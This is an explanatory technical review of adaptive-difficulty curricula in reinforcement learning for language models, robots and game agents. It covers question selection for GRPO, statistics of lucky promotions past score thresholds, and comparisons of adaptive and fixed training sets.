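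If the policy gets four of the 16 attempts right, for example, the actual standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Some questions are chosen at random so that the selector also gets feedback on questions it would have rejected. Removing these random choices lowered final accuracy by only 0.3 points, while making half of the choices random lowered it by 2.1 points.

Goldilocks beat ordinary GRPO with all five policies tested, which had between one and seven billion parameters. Its accuracy was 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, and it matched GRPO's final score in 28% to 64% fewer training steps. The comparison accounts for the selector's computation, because the selector used one of the eight processors and the policy had to train with smaller batches. Mahrooghi and colleagues repeated the comparison for one policy with four random seeds, and the difference of about four points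 was much larger than the variation between runs. All the experiments were in mathematics, so it is unknown whether a selector could achieve similar gains in tasks such as programming.

They also tested an earlier method called PCL, in which the second model predicts the success rate and picks questions near 50%. It did worse than ordinary GRPO with four of the five policies. This is surprising at first, because the standard deviation is highest at 50%, so with perfect predictions PCL and their own method would choose the same questions.

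The difference comes from questions that the predictor can't tell apart. Suppose the policy always solves half of them and never solves the other half. The best prediction of the success rate is 50%, so PCL would rate all of these questions as ideal, even though all attempts at any given question would get the same reward. A selector that predicts the standard deviation would learn to predict zero. More generally, if the success rates of a set of questions have mean m and variance v, then the average reward variance within a question is m(1 − m) − v.

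The training records fit this explanation. PCL kept the average reward closer to 50%, but Goldilocks produced fewer uniform groups. A batch average of 50% is therefore not enough to show that a target-rate rule is working, and a trainer should also check what share of the groups are mixed.

Keeping a record for each question is more useful when the pool is small enough for questions to repeat. On a dataset of about 50,000 problems, MoPPS, which keeps such records, scored 38.9% with the largest policy, while Goldilocks scored 36.0%. Goldilocks did better with the other four policies.

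### Searching for the 50% level in each environment

With a task generator, the trainer can look for a suitable difficulty level instead of a suitable question. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this when training Zyphra's language model on Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments. The model could solve some environments beyond level 100 but could rarely solve others even at level 0. Starting them all at level 0 would have wasted much of this stage of training, which lasted only 400 steps.

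Before training, the researchers therefore searched for the level in each environment where the policy had a 50% success rate. They assumed that the success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as the difficulty d increases:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − m)/s))

Here m is the level with a 50% success rate, and s controls how gradually the curve falls. The search starts with a pool of possible curves for each environment, all with equal weight. It draws one at random, with higher-weighted curves more likely, and has the policy attempt a problem at the level where that curve predicts 50%. It then raises the weight of the curves that predicted the result well and lowers the weight of the others. If the policy gets eight of 16 attempts right at a level where one curve predicted 50% and another predicted 80%, the result is about 35 times more likely under the first curve, so its weight relative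 to the second rises by that factor. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, gradually concentrates the attempts around the level with a 50% success rate. Some attempts also go to levels with predicted success rates between 25% and 75%, in case the early results were misleading.

Once training begins, the difficulty goes up one level if the policy gets more than 70% of the attempts in a group right, and down one level if it gets them all wrong. Otherwise it stays the same. With 16 attempts per group, moving up requires at least 12 successes. If all the problems at a level were equally hard, a policy with a 50% success rate would move up after about 4% of groups, and one with a 20% success rate would move down after about 3%. The level therefore changes slowly when the success rate is between 20% and 50%. Washbourne and colleagues start from a 50% target and then use thresholds, so the two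 approaches can be combined.

However, the usual GRPO argument for 50% doesn't quite apply to their system, because they divide each relative reward by the group's average instead of its standard deviation. By the same algebra that gives Bay and Yearick's formula, the update is then proportional to the failure rate, 1 − k/G, as long as at least one attempt succeeds. A group with two successes out of 16 would therefore produce a larger update than a group with eight. A 50% level still gives plenty of mixed groups, and it is where an attempt gives the most information about the curve, but a somewhat harder level might have produced larger updates.

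### How often does a policy pass by luck?

A promotion check is a statistical test of whether the policy's true success rate is high enough, based on a batch score.

Very small samples make this decision crude. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that eight attempts can only give scores that are multiples of 1/8. Seven out of eight is 87.5%, so a 90% threshold requires all eight attempts to succeed. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would pass 17% of the time.

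With 32 independent attempts, a model needs at least 29 successes to pass. If it has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the probability of exactly j successes is the number of ways to choose which j attempts succeed, multiplied by 0.8^j × 0.2^(32−j). Adding these probabilities for j = 29 to 32 gives a 9.3% chance of passing.

That may be acceptable for a single check, but a loop checks repeatedly. The chance that the policy fails ten separate checks in a row is (1 − 0.093)¹⁰, or about 38%, so it has a 62% chance of passing at least once. Larger samples help a lot if the true rate is well below the threshold:

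| Independent attempts per check | Successes needed | 80% policy passes one check | 80% policy passes at least one of ten | 85% policy passes one check | 85% policy passes at least one of ten | 95% policy passes one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 29 | 9.3% | 62% | 27% | 96% | 93% |
| 64 | 58 | 1.8% | 17% | 14% | 77% | 96% |
| 128 | 116 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 35% | 99% |

The ten-check figures assume that the policy has stopped improving. If it's still learning, it will go through fewer checks at 80%, and an early promotion does less harm because the policy would soon have reached the threshold anyway. The main danger is a policy that has levelled off just below the threshold, because with enough checks it will almost certainly pass one by chance.

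Individual results can also vary a lot between runs even when the total is steady. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three identical runs of a robot agent completed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks. Yet 20 of those tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and the totals stayed close only because these changes cancelled out. A loop that sets one difficulty for everything can rely on the total, but a loop with a separate level for each environment can't, because each promotion depends on far fewer results.

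### Why eight attempts at one problem are not eight independent tests

The calculations above assume that the attempts are independent, but GRPO needs several attempts at each problem. A batch of 32 attempts may cover only four problems, and if those four happen to be easy, the measured success rate will be too high.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the policy always solves 80% of the problems at a level and never solves the other 20%. If it attempts 32 different problems once each, its chance of passing a 90% threshold is still 9.3%. If it attempts four problems eight times each, it passes whenever all four are solvable, with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The repeated attempts add no information, so the batch is effectively a sample of four problems.

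At the other extreme, all the problems at a level are equally hard for the policy, and it doesn't matter how the attempts are divided. Real levels lie somewhere in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the general case, with n problems and K attempts at each:

variance of the average score = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem / K) / n

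More attempts at each problem reduce only the second term, the variance within problems, while more problems reduce both terms. In one of Miller's examples, the problems' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between problems is 1/12 and the average variance within a problem is 1/6. Attempting 32 problems once each gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Using the same 32 attempts on four problems, eight each, gives about 16 points, roughly the same as attempting ten problems once each.

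Statisticians correct for this with *clustered* standard errors, which treat related results as a group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can also cluster repeated answers to the same question.

The same problem affects Zeng and colleagues' promotion rule, which requires at least 128 attempts in their experiments but may draw them from only eight problems. In the all-or-nothing case, a policy with an 80% success rate would pass a check on eight problems 17% of the time, not 0.09%. The risk is probably much lower for sorting, where all lists of the same length are about equally hard. It could be higher for Sudoku, where puzzles at the same level can have different sizes.

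### Reducing false promotions

The simplest remedy is a larger minimum sample, preferably with more problems rather than more attempts at each one. The main drawback is delay, because a loop with hundreds of environments already collects results from each one slowly. A larger sample also includes more attempts by earlier, usually weaker versions of the policy, which can delay the move to harder tasks after the policy has improved.

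If the rule can also lower the difficulty, setting the demotion threshold below the promotion threshold prevents constant switching. With a single threshold of 90%, a policy that succeeds on 80% of attempts would be promoted after 9% of its 32-attempt checks and demoted after all the others. If demotion instead requires a score below 70%, the policy moves up after 9% of checks, moves down after another 9%, and otherwise stays at the same level. The gap doesn't make a lucky promotion any less likely, but the lower threshold gives the loop a way to reverse one. However, a policy may stay for a long time at a level that doesn't suit it because its scores fall between the thresholds.

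A *sequential test* saves attempts by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To decide between a 90% and an 80% success rate, it keeps a running total. Each success adds ln(0.9/0.8), about 0.12, and each failure subtracts ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.69, so one failure cancels nearly six successes. The test ends when the total reaches an upper limit, which favours 90%, or a lower limit, which favours 80%. The trainer sets both limits according to the acceptable error rates.

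*AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes sequential tests for AI agents, gives an example with a 5% chance of failing an agent whose true success rate is 90% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is 80%. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs about 109. The sequential test needs about 52 on average if the true rate is 90%, and the paper gives 34 if it is 80%. The 34 looks too low, since the standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases, but 54 is still about half as many attempts as the fixed test needs.

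These savings require independent attempts and a success rate that stays the same during the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which develops stopping rules for language-model evaluations, warns that choosing items adaptively or letting the model change may make the stopping decisions invalid. A training loop normally does both, so the trainer would have to pause updates during the test and draw problems at random from one level. Repeated checks are still a problem with sequential tests. If each test has a 10% chance of passing a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, ten tests have a 65% chance of passing it at least once.

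A trainer can limit the risk of a false promotion over the whole run by dividing a fixed error allowance among all the checks. This works because the chance of at least one false promotion can't be greater than the sum of the chances at each check. For example, a trainer who expects ten checks and accepts a total risk of 5% can allow 0.5% per check. If the threshold is 90% and the policy's true success rate is 80%, each check then needs about 100 independent attempts. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) divides its error allowance this way for robot policies that move from simulation to the real world, where a false promotion means promoting an unsafe policy.

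Another option is to confirm a pass on fresh tasks. If an 80% policy has to score 90% on two separate sets of 32 problems, its chance of passing both is 0.093², or about 0.9%. This is half the risk of a single check on 64 problems. It also takes fewer attempts, about 35 per check on average for this policy, because the second set is needed only after a pass on the first. But a 95% policy, which should be promoted, passes only 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the single check. The tutoring study tests a similar safeguard, in which students must stay above the threshold for two or three consecutive opportunities.

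The second set has to be new because the first score is biased by selection. The loop retests only after a high score, and some high scores are luck. If the policy has trained on the first set, it may also have learned the answers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly use the same benchmark to decide which changes to keep, and proves that the history of past promotions matters for a natural class of threshold rules. A generator makes it easy to avoid reusing tasks, but with a fixed pool, every problem set aside for confirmation is one fewer for training.

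How far to take these remedies depends on how much harm a false promotion would do. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* deliberately uses a lenient check to decide whether to keep a new version of its robot agent's software. A version with no real benefit passes about 28% of the time. The researchers accept this because promotion only determines what the procedure keeps, and they base all their claims of improvement on held-out tasks, which they run three times for each version.

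## How did robots and game-playing agents learn this way?

Robotics and game researchers developed many of these mechanisms before anyone applied them to language models. A simulated robot can attempt a task millions of times. A program can easily check whether the robot reached a target or fell over, and the designer can make the task harder by moving the target or raising a step.

### Goals that the agent reaches some of the time

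In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach any point in a maze. The reward was 1 if the agent got close enough to the target in time and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant point, so choosing targets at random wastes most of its attempts. Penalising the agent for its distance from the target didn't solve this, because a four-legged robot trained that way learned to stay where it was.

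The researchers instead trained on targets that the current policy reached between 10% and 90% of the time. Their loop repeats five steps:

1. Take 200 new targets from a generator network and 100 old ones from a store of earlier targets.
2. Train the policy on them.
3. Calculate the share of successful attempts at each target.
4. Label a target as suitable if its share is between 0.1 and 0.9.
5. Retrain the generator to produce more targets like the suitable ones.

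The generator is one of two networks in a *generative adversarial network*. The other learns to recognise suitable targets, and the generator learns to produce targets that the other network classifies as suitable. The old targets keep the policy from forgetting places it has already learned to reach.

In a maze with several paths, a simple moving point's average success rate over all reachable targets rose from 1.4% at the start to 53% by the tenth iteration and 98% by the hundredth. In the four-legged robot's maze, only about 20% of the training targets were in the suitable range at any time. Even so, the robot learned almost as fast as with a far more resource-intensive method that tested random targets and kept only the suitable ones.

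Any lower limit below 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave much the same result, probably because a wrongly labelled target wastes only a few attempts, whereas a wrong promotion changes the difficulty of a whole environment. The upper limit does depend on Florensa and colleagues' stated assumption that a good enough policy can reach every reachable target reliably. If chance capped the success rate for some target at 60%, the loop would never treat that target as mastered.

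### The AlphaGo Zero gate

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned by playing against itself, so the strength of its opponent set the difficulty. The best network so far played the training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

The margin was meant to filter out luck. If the two networks were equally strong, the new one would win 50% of the games on average, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and would pass about 2% of the time. Passing by luck would do little harm, since the new opponent would be as strong as the old one. The gate could also reject real improvements, because a network with a true win rate of 55% would fail about half the time, but another candidate followed 1,000 steps later.

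*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced the successor, AlphaZero. It updates a single network continually and always uses the latest version to play both sides, with no gate that a new version must pass first.

This works partly because the opponent in self-play is a copy of the policy, so it can't suddenly become far too strong or too weak. A search also helps choose the moves by looking ahead from each position, evaluating about 16,000 Go positions a second. The network trains to imitate the moves the search rates highest, which are usually better than its own first choice, so even a slightly worse network can produce useful games. Training also mixes games from many recent versions of the network, which limits the effect of one bad update.

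AlphaZero, which didn't use the gate, won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This shows that a program can reach that strength without the gate, but the match doesn't measure the effect of removing it because the two programs also differed in other ways.

### Terrains that produce new terrains

A self-playing program gets new challenges from its opponent, but an obstacle course doesn't change by itself. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a loop that creates new courses while it trains agents to cross them. Each agent is a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world with gaps, stumps and rough ground. It gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and effort, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

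Every course has its own agent. Once the agent scores 200, its course can produce "children", copies of the course with random changes such as wider gaps or higher stumps. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent. The loop admits the child only if that agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that look too hard or too easy. Courses unlike the existing ones get priority. At most 20 courses are active at once, and the loop removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

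The loop also regularly tests each agent on the other courses and replaces a course's agent if another does better. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a child course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. The loop then moved this agent back to the flat course, where it learned a faster, upright walk and scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent after the same amount of training.

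Wang and colleagues compared POET with an ordinary promotion threshold. For courses that POET had solved, they trained new agents on a sequence from flat ground to the target course, moving to a slightly harder course whenever the agent scored 200. These agents often solved the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the two harder groups. Without transfers between courses, POET solved none of the hardest group. This suggests that a single sequence can leave out skills the agent needs later. The crouching walker, for example, learned to stand only because of a detour over stumps.

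The comparison favours POET in two ways. The new agents had to reach specific courses chosen from those POET had already solved. They also got only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target, excluding its work on other branches. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, adds that the original test world was limited and that there was no general way to measure the loop's progress.

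### Widening the simulation for a robot hand

A simulated robot never behaves exactly like a real one. Engineers often deal with this by *domain randomization*, varying properties such as friction and motor delay during training so that the policy can cope with the real robot's properties. They have to choose a range for each property. A narrow range may not include the real robot's value, but widening it makes the task much harder to learn.

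Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this choice at OpenAI. In their method, *automatic domain randomization*, each property starts at a single value, which the researchers based on measurements of the real hand. The range then grows as the policy improves:

1. Choose a property at random, such as the size of the cube, and one end of its current range.
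2. Set the property to exactly that value, and draw all the others at random from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy and count how many goals it achieves before it fails, up to 50. A goal is either a quarter turn of one face or a flip of the whole cube.
4. After 240 such runs for the same end of the range, calculate the average. If it is at least 20, widen the range slightly at that end. If it is 10 or less, narrow it. Otherwise, leave it alone.
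5. Discard the results and start collecting again.

The policy trains on all of the runs, about half of which test an edge in this way, while the rest draw every property at random.

The edge test can catch failures that an average over the whole range would hide. A policy that handles medium-sized cubes well but drops the largest ones will still succeed on most random draws. But the test sets only one property to its limit at a time, so difficult combinations, such as a very large cube with very low friction, come up only by chance.

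A threshold of 20 out of 50 is stricter than it sounds because one failure ends the run. If every goal were equally hard, the policy would need to succeed on about 96% of goals to average 20 per run, and about 91% to average 10. The ranges grow slowly. Each step changes the limit on the cube's size by about 0.3%, so moving the upper limit from 5.7 cm to its final value of 6.6 cm takes about 50 net steps. By the end, the simulated strength of gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

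The researchers tested their best policy, which had trained for months, in ten trials on the real hand. Separate software worked out the moves that would solve the cube, and the policy only had to carry them out. The test sequence required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. The hand completed all of it in two trials and at least half of it in six. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the system relied on cameras for the face angles as well, the hand never finished the sequence and got halfway in two trials.

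Much of this success came from the long training. After two weeks of training with equal computing power, a policy with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 goals on the real hand and one with manually chosen ranges averaged 1.8, and neither got halfway in any trial. The benefit was clearer on an easier task, turning a block to a given orientation. With equal training time, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand and the one with manual ranges averaged 2.7. In simulation, the automatic policy scored slightly lower, 40.5 to 42.5, so choosing by simulated score would have selected the policy that did worse on the real hand.

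Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening helped, or only the wide ranges it led to. They trained new policies on four fixed sets of ranges taken from different stages of an earlier automatic run. All of these policies improved more slowly than one whose ranges grew, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. They measured this only in simulation, on the block task.

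### Terrain levels for walking robots

Averaging 240 runs before each change takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) gave each simulated robot its own difficulty level and changed it after a single attempt. They trained about 4,000 four-legged robots at once, all with the same policy. Each robot started in the middle of an 8-metre square of terrain and received a direction and speed to follow.

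The robot moves up a level if it walks off its square, and down a level if it covers less than half the distance its target speed requires. With a target speed of 0.3 metres per second, it should cover 6 metres in a 20-second attempt, so it moves up if it crosses the edge, at least 4 metres away, and down if it covers less than 3 metres. Over the levels, the steps and obstacles rise from 5 cm to 20 cm, and the slopes steepen from flat to 25 degrees.

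One attempt is weak evidence, so robots often end up at the wrong level. These errors matter less than in a loop with one level per environment, because the policy learns from thousands of robots and the errors largely cancel out. The spread of the robots over the levels also shows how well the policy is doing. After 500 updates, it could cross slopes and go down stairs but still struggled to climb them. After 1,000, robots had reached the top level on every type of terrain.

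A robot that passes the top level goes to a randomly chosen level, so the policy keeps training on easy terrain and is less likely to forget it. Training can therefore continue indefinitely without harder levels. Once the robots are spread evenly over all the levels, the researchers conclude that the policy has learned the whole task.

Training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas Rudin and colleagues cite 12 to 120 hours for earlier walking policies. It was faster mostly because the processor simulated thousands of robots in parallel. In simulation, the policy climbed and descended 20 cm steps almost every time. It also worked on a real robot, but with a lower top speed because the robot's terrain map was imperfect. The researchers say that starting on easy terrain was essential, but their main experiments varied the number of robots and the batch size with the curriculum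 switched off. They switched it off because a better policy gets harder terrain, which lowers its total reward.

### Ranking tasks without a pass mark

A success rate doesn't show whether a policy could get better at a task or whether the result depends on luck. Suppose a policy wins each of two games half the time. The first is a coin toss, so no player can do better, but a perfect player would always win the second. A rule that aims for a 50% success rate would treat both games as equally useful for training. Regret, the gap between the best possible win rate and the policy's win rate, is 0 for the coin toss and 0.5 for the second game.

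PAIRED (2020) uses regret to create new environments, such as mazes. It trains three networks together: the policy, a second policy called the *antagonist*, and a designer that builds the mazes. The designer's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the policy's average score, so scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.6. The reward is zero for an impossible maze, because both fail, and for a trivial one, because both succeed. As the policy learns the mazes that only the antagonist could solve, the designer has to find new ones.

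However, the antagonist is only a substitute for a perfect player. If a maze has a solution that neither policy has learned yet, its estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze.

Prioritized Level Replay (2021) chooses among levels that a generator has already produced, without an antagonist or a designer, by estimating how much the policy can still learn from each one. As the policy plays a level, a value network like the one in PPO predicts its score, and the loop measures how far these predictions are from what happens next. It replays the levels with the largest errors most often, along with some it hasn't tried recently, since their measurements may be out of date. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, combining this method with the best earlier one raised scores on new levels to more than 76% above those from standard training.

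*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a similar signal, the disagreement between several value networks. Their estimates differ for goals that the agent reaches only sometimes, but not for goals it always or never reaches.

Neither method has a promotion step, so a policy can't be promoted by luck. But prediction errors never disappear on a level with a random outcome, so a loop that relies on them could keep replaying that level. A ranking also always puts some level first, even if the policy has mastered every level in the pool. A success rate is better for detecting that the policy needs harder levels.

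### Language models that define the curriculum

Most of these methods need a person to decide what can vary, such as the height of a step or the size of a cube. This choice is harder for a task with several stages, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to make it.

The model first divides the task into subtasks. To open a drawer, for example, the robot must reach the drawer, grip the handle and pull. For each subtask, the model writes a short program that produces easier and harder versions, and puts some of them in order of difficulty. An easy version might require the robot to open the drawer only 25% of the way, a harder one 50%, and the full task 100%. The robot gets a reward of 1 for completing a subtask and 0 otherwise. A conventional curriculum algorithm then uses the robot's training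 results to choose which versions come next. The paper calls this algorithm *active* domain randomization, which has the same initials as OpenAI's method but works differently.

Heravi and colleagues tested the system on five simulated tasks, training five policies for each and running each policy 1,000 times. A policy that got a reward only for completing the whole task never succeeded at any of them. The other success rates were:

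| Task | Subtasks without a curriculum | Hand-written rewards for partial progress | Curriculum designed by people | LEACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 11.8% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| Put ketchup in a basket | 0% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 8.2% | 21.1% | 79.7% | 60.6% |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 75.9% |

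The paper's text gives 32.8% instead of 11.8% for the bowl task without a curriculum, but either figure is far below LEACL's. Even though people chose the subtasks in that comparison, dividing the task was not enough, and the robot also needed easier versions of each subtask.

The researchers conclude that language models "rival or even surpass human experts" at designing curricula, though the results support "rival" better than "surpass". LEACL scored higher than the human-designed curriculum only on the ketchup task, where the difference is within the margin of error, and it was 13 to 19 points behind on the last two tasks. The human experts were the researchers themselves, who revised their curricula several times. The model produced its curricula without revision for individual tasks, which saves considerable work, but it still needed people to list the conditions it could use to describe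 a task, such as how far a drawer is open.

Other projects have given language models a larger role. Heravi and colleagues cite Eurekaverse, which uses a language model to create obstacle courses for four-legged robots, and CurricuLLM, which uses one to plan a sequence of subtasks and then write the reward function for each.

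## Does adjusting difficulty beat a fixed set of tasks?

In direct tests on language models, adjusting difficulty beat fixed ranges that were much too easy or too wide. Whether it beats a sensible mix of easy and hard tasks is less certain, and some controlled experiments found that task order made no difference. Several of the largest gains also come from comparisons that changed both the tasks and how they were chosen.

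### The same tasks with and without adaptation

*REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduced a library of computer-generated reasoning tasks, includes a simple test of raising difficulty at a score threshold. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a task in which longer words are harder. One run started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones when performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. The other used words of all lengths from the start. The run with the threshold learned faster and finished with higher scores at every length. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one task and one model.

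Zeng and colleagues compared their 90% threshold rule with three fixed ranges of difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base separately on sorting and on multiplication, where higher levels have numbers with more digits. The fixed runs drew problems evenly from levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 or 0 to 100. They tested each trained model on 4,000 new problems from its training environment, at levels 0 to 19, and on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training.

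With levels 0 to 1, the policy soon solved every task, the share of mixed groups fell to zero and learning stopped. With the widest range, there were always some mixed groups, but far fewer than in the adaptive run. These runs used DAPO, so a low share of mixed groups also made each training step slower.

The range from 0 to 20 was a stronger baseline because it matched the levels in the first test. The adaptive run did about as well or better on that test without using knowledge of those levels. A designer who already knew the right range might therefore gain little from adaptation, at least on sorting problems.

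Few designers could guess the right difficulty range for each of hundreds of environments. Zeng and colleagues also trained four models, with 1.5 to seven billion parameters, on 256 environments at once, and compared the adaptive rule with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment. The fixed range covered every level the adaptive runs had reached, but all four models did better on the unseen environments with the adaptive rule.

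However, this fixed range is a weak baseline. In an environment where the policy can only reach level 3, 17 of the 21 levels are too hard. The test problems came from levels 0 to 4, which made up less than a quarter of the fixed range. A stronger baseline would give each environment its own fixed range, based on the levels an adaptive run reached. Akkaya and colleagues ran a similar control for their robot hand and found that widening the range gradually still helped. Without that control here, it is unclear how much of the gain came from raising the difficulty over time and how much from finding a suitable level for each environment.

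### Gains over ordinary datasets

*RLVE* reports results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model whose scores had levelled off after long training on a fixed dataset. Training it on all 400 adaptive environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continued training on the old dataset raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

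But the model had already learned most of what it could from the old dataset, so the 400 environments, which were new to it, might have helped even at a fixed difficulty. Also, a different team trained the comparison model, so other training settings may have differed.

In a second comparison, Zeng and colleagues used the same training setup to train OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K. After the same number of steps, the model trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. It did better on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, and about the same on the AIME competition problems. This comparison also changes the tasks, from mathematics alone to a much wider variety.

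The variety of training environments has a large effect of its own. When the researchers trained on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, all with adaptive difficulty, each increase improved all four models' accuracy on unseen environments. Even one environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem.

Xu and colleagues compared their target-rate system with two fixed datasets and with Zeng and colleagues' method. The scores are averages over five reasoning benchmarks:

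| Training tasks | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues' adaptive environments | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| Xu and colleagues' adaptive environments | 40.2 | 54.3 |

Their system had the highest average for both models, but its lead over the next best was only 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. It came first in six of the ten comparisons. Repeated runs of the system on the smaller model differed by almost 0.8 points, and the researchers report no repeats for the alternatives, so the 0.7-point lead could be due to chance. The other adaptive method beat both fixed datasets with the larger model but lost to both with the smaller one, so adjusting difficulty alone does not guarantee a better result than a good fixed dataset.

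The runs also used different amounts of compute, although Xu and colleagues describe the training budgets as comparable. Each run had 1,300 steps with the same number of problems and attempts, but for the larger model their system took about 960 GPU-hours, compared with 475 for MATH and 490 for DeepMath-103K. Most of the extra time went on longer answers. In the last 700 steps, the average answer had 5,427 tokens (words or parts of words) with their system, 1,877 with MATH and 2,301 with DeepMath-103K. The researchers attribute the longer answers to harder problems that need more reasoning.

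Models trained on the fixed datasets might not have gained much from more training time, because their scores levelled off while the adaptive system's were still rising after 1,000 steps. Even so, the results don't show which method gives the best score for a given number of GPU-hours.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the system at a time, are better evidence that adaptation helps because the environments stayed the same. Replacing the difficulty rule with random levels lowered the larger model's accuracy, as did drawing from all the environments at random instead of keeping an active set. The first ablation also changed the number of problems per environment to five, so the difficulty rule may not explain the whole difference. As in *RLVE*, scores also rose as the number of environments grew, here from 8 to 2,739.

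### Choosing among categories with a bandit

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, kept the problems fixed and changed how often the policy saw each category. This is the bandit method that the easy-to-hard study calls Self-Evolve. A category can be a difficulty level, a type of problem or a combination of the two. Each category has a score, which starts at 0 and changes whenever the category appears in a batch:

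new score = α × (average size of the advantages) + (1 − α) × old score

The size of an advantage ignores its sign, so −0.6 counts as 0.6. α controls how quickly old results lose influence. The chance of choosing a category is proportional to e^(score/τ), so a smaller τ favours the highest scores more strongly. If τ is 0.4, for example, a category with a score of 1 is chosen about 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 0.6.

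For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, the average size of GRPO's advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is 1 at a 50% success rate, 0.8 at 20% or 80%, and 0.6 at 10% or 90%. The bandit therefore favours problems that the policy solves about half the time. It also avoids PCL's weakness, because a category containing only problems that the policy always or never solves would score zero.

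Chen and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the policy combines several numbers to reach a target. Zebra puzzles require it to match people or houses to properties using written clues, and ARC-1D requires it to infer a rule from three examples. The policy trained on three difficulty levels of each puzzle and took its test on a harder fourth level. For mathematics, it trained on the MATH dataset and took several tests, the hardest of which was AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. These are the accuracies on the hardest tests, in percent:

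| Test | 3B model, random order | 3B, easy to hard | 3B, bandit | 7B model, random order | 7B, easy to hard | 7B, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| AIME24 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

The bandit beat random order by six to seven points on all three puzzles with the three-billion-parameter model. With the seven-billion-parameter model, it did better on two tests and slightly worse on two others. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already make progress on harder problems and so needs less guidance.

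Some of these differences are small given the size of the tests. The 2.5-point gain on AIME24 is less than one problem out of 30. Each puzzle test had 200 problems, so a single score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. All the scores come from the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, in each run. On the levels used in training, the bandit's lead was at most three points, so its main benefit was on harder problems.

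A fixed task order can hurt performance. On Countdown, the smaller model scored almost 16 points lower when trained from easy to hard than when trained in random order, possibly because it spent too long on easy problems. Going from hard to easy also gave poor results.

In another experiment, the smaller model trained on all three puzzles at once, with a separate category for each of the nine combinations of puzzle and level. The bandit raised accuracy on the hardest level from 25.4% to 31.2% for Zebra and from 25.1% to 32.7% for ARC-1D, but only from 41.8% to 42.8% for Countdown. It also raised accuracy on the hardest Countdown level from 15.9% to 22.4% when the policy trained with PPO, so its advantage doesn't depend on GRPO.

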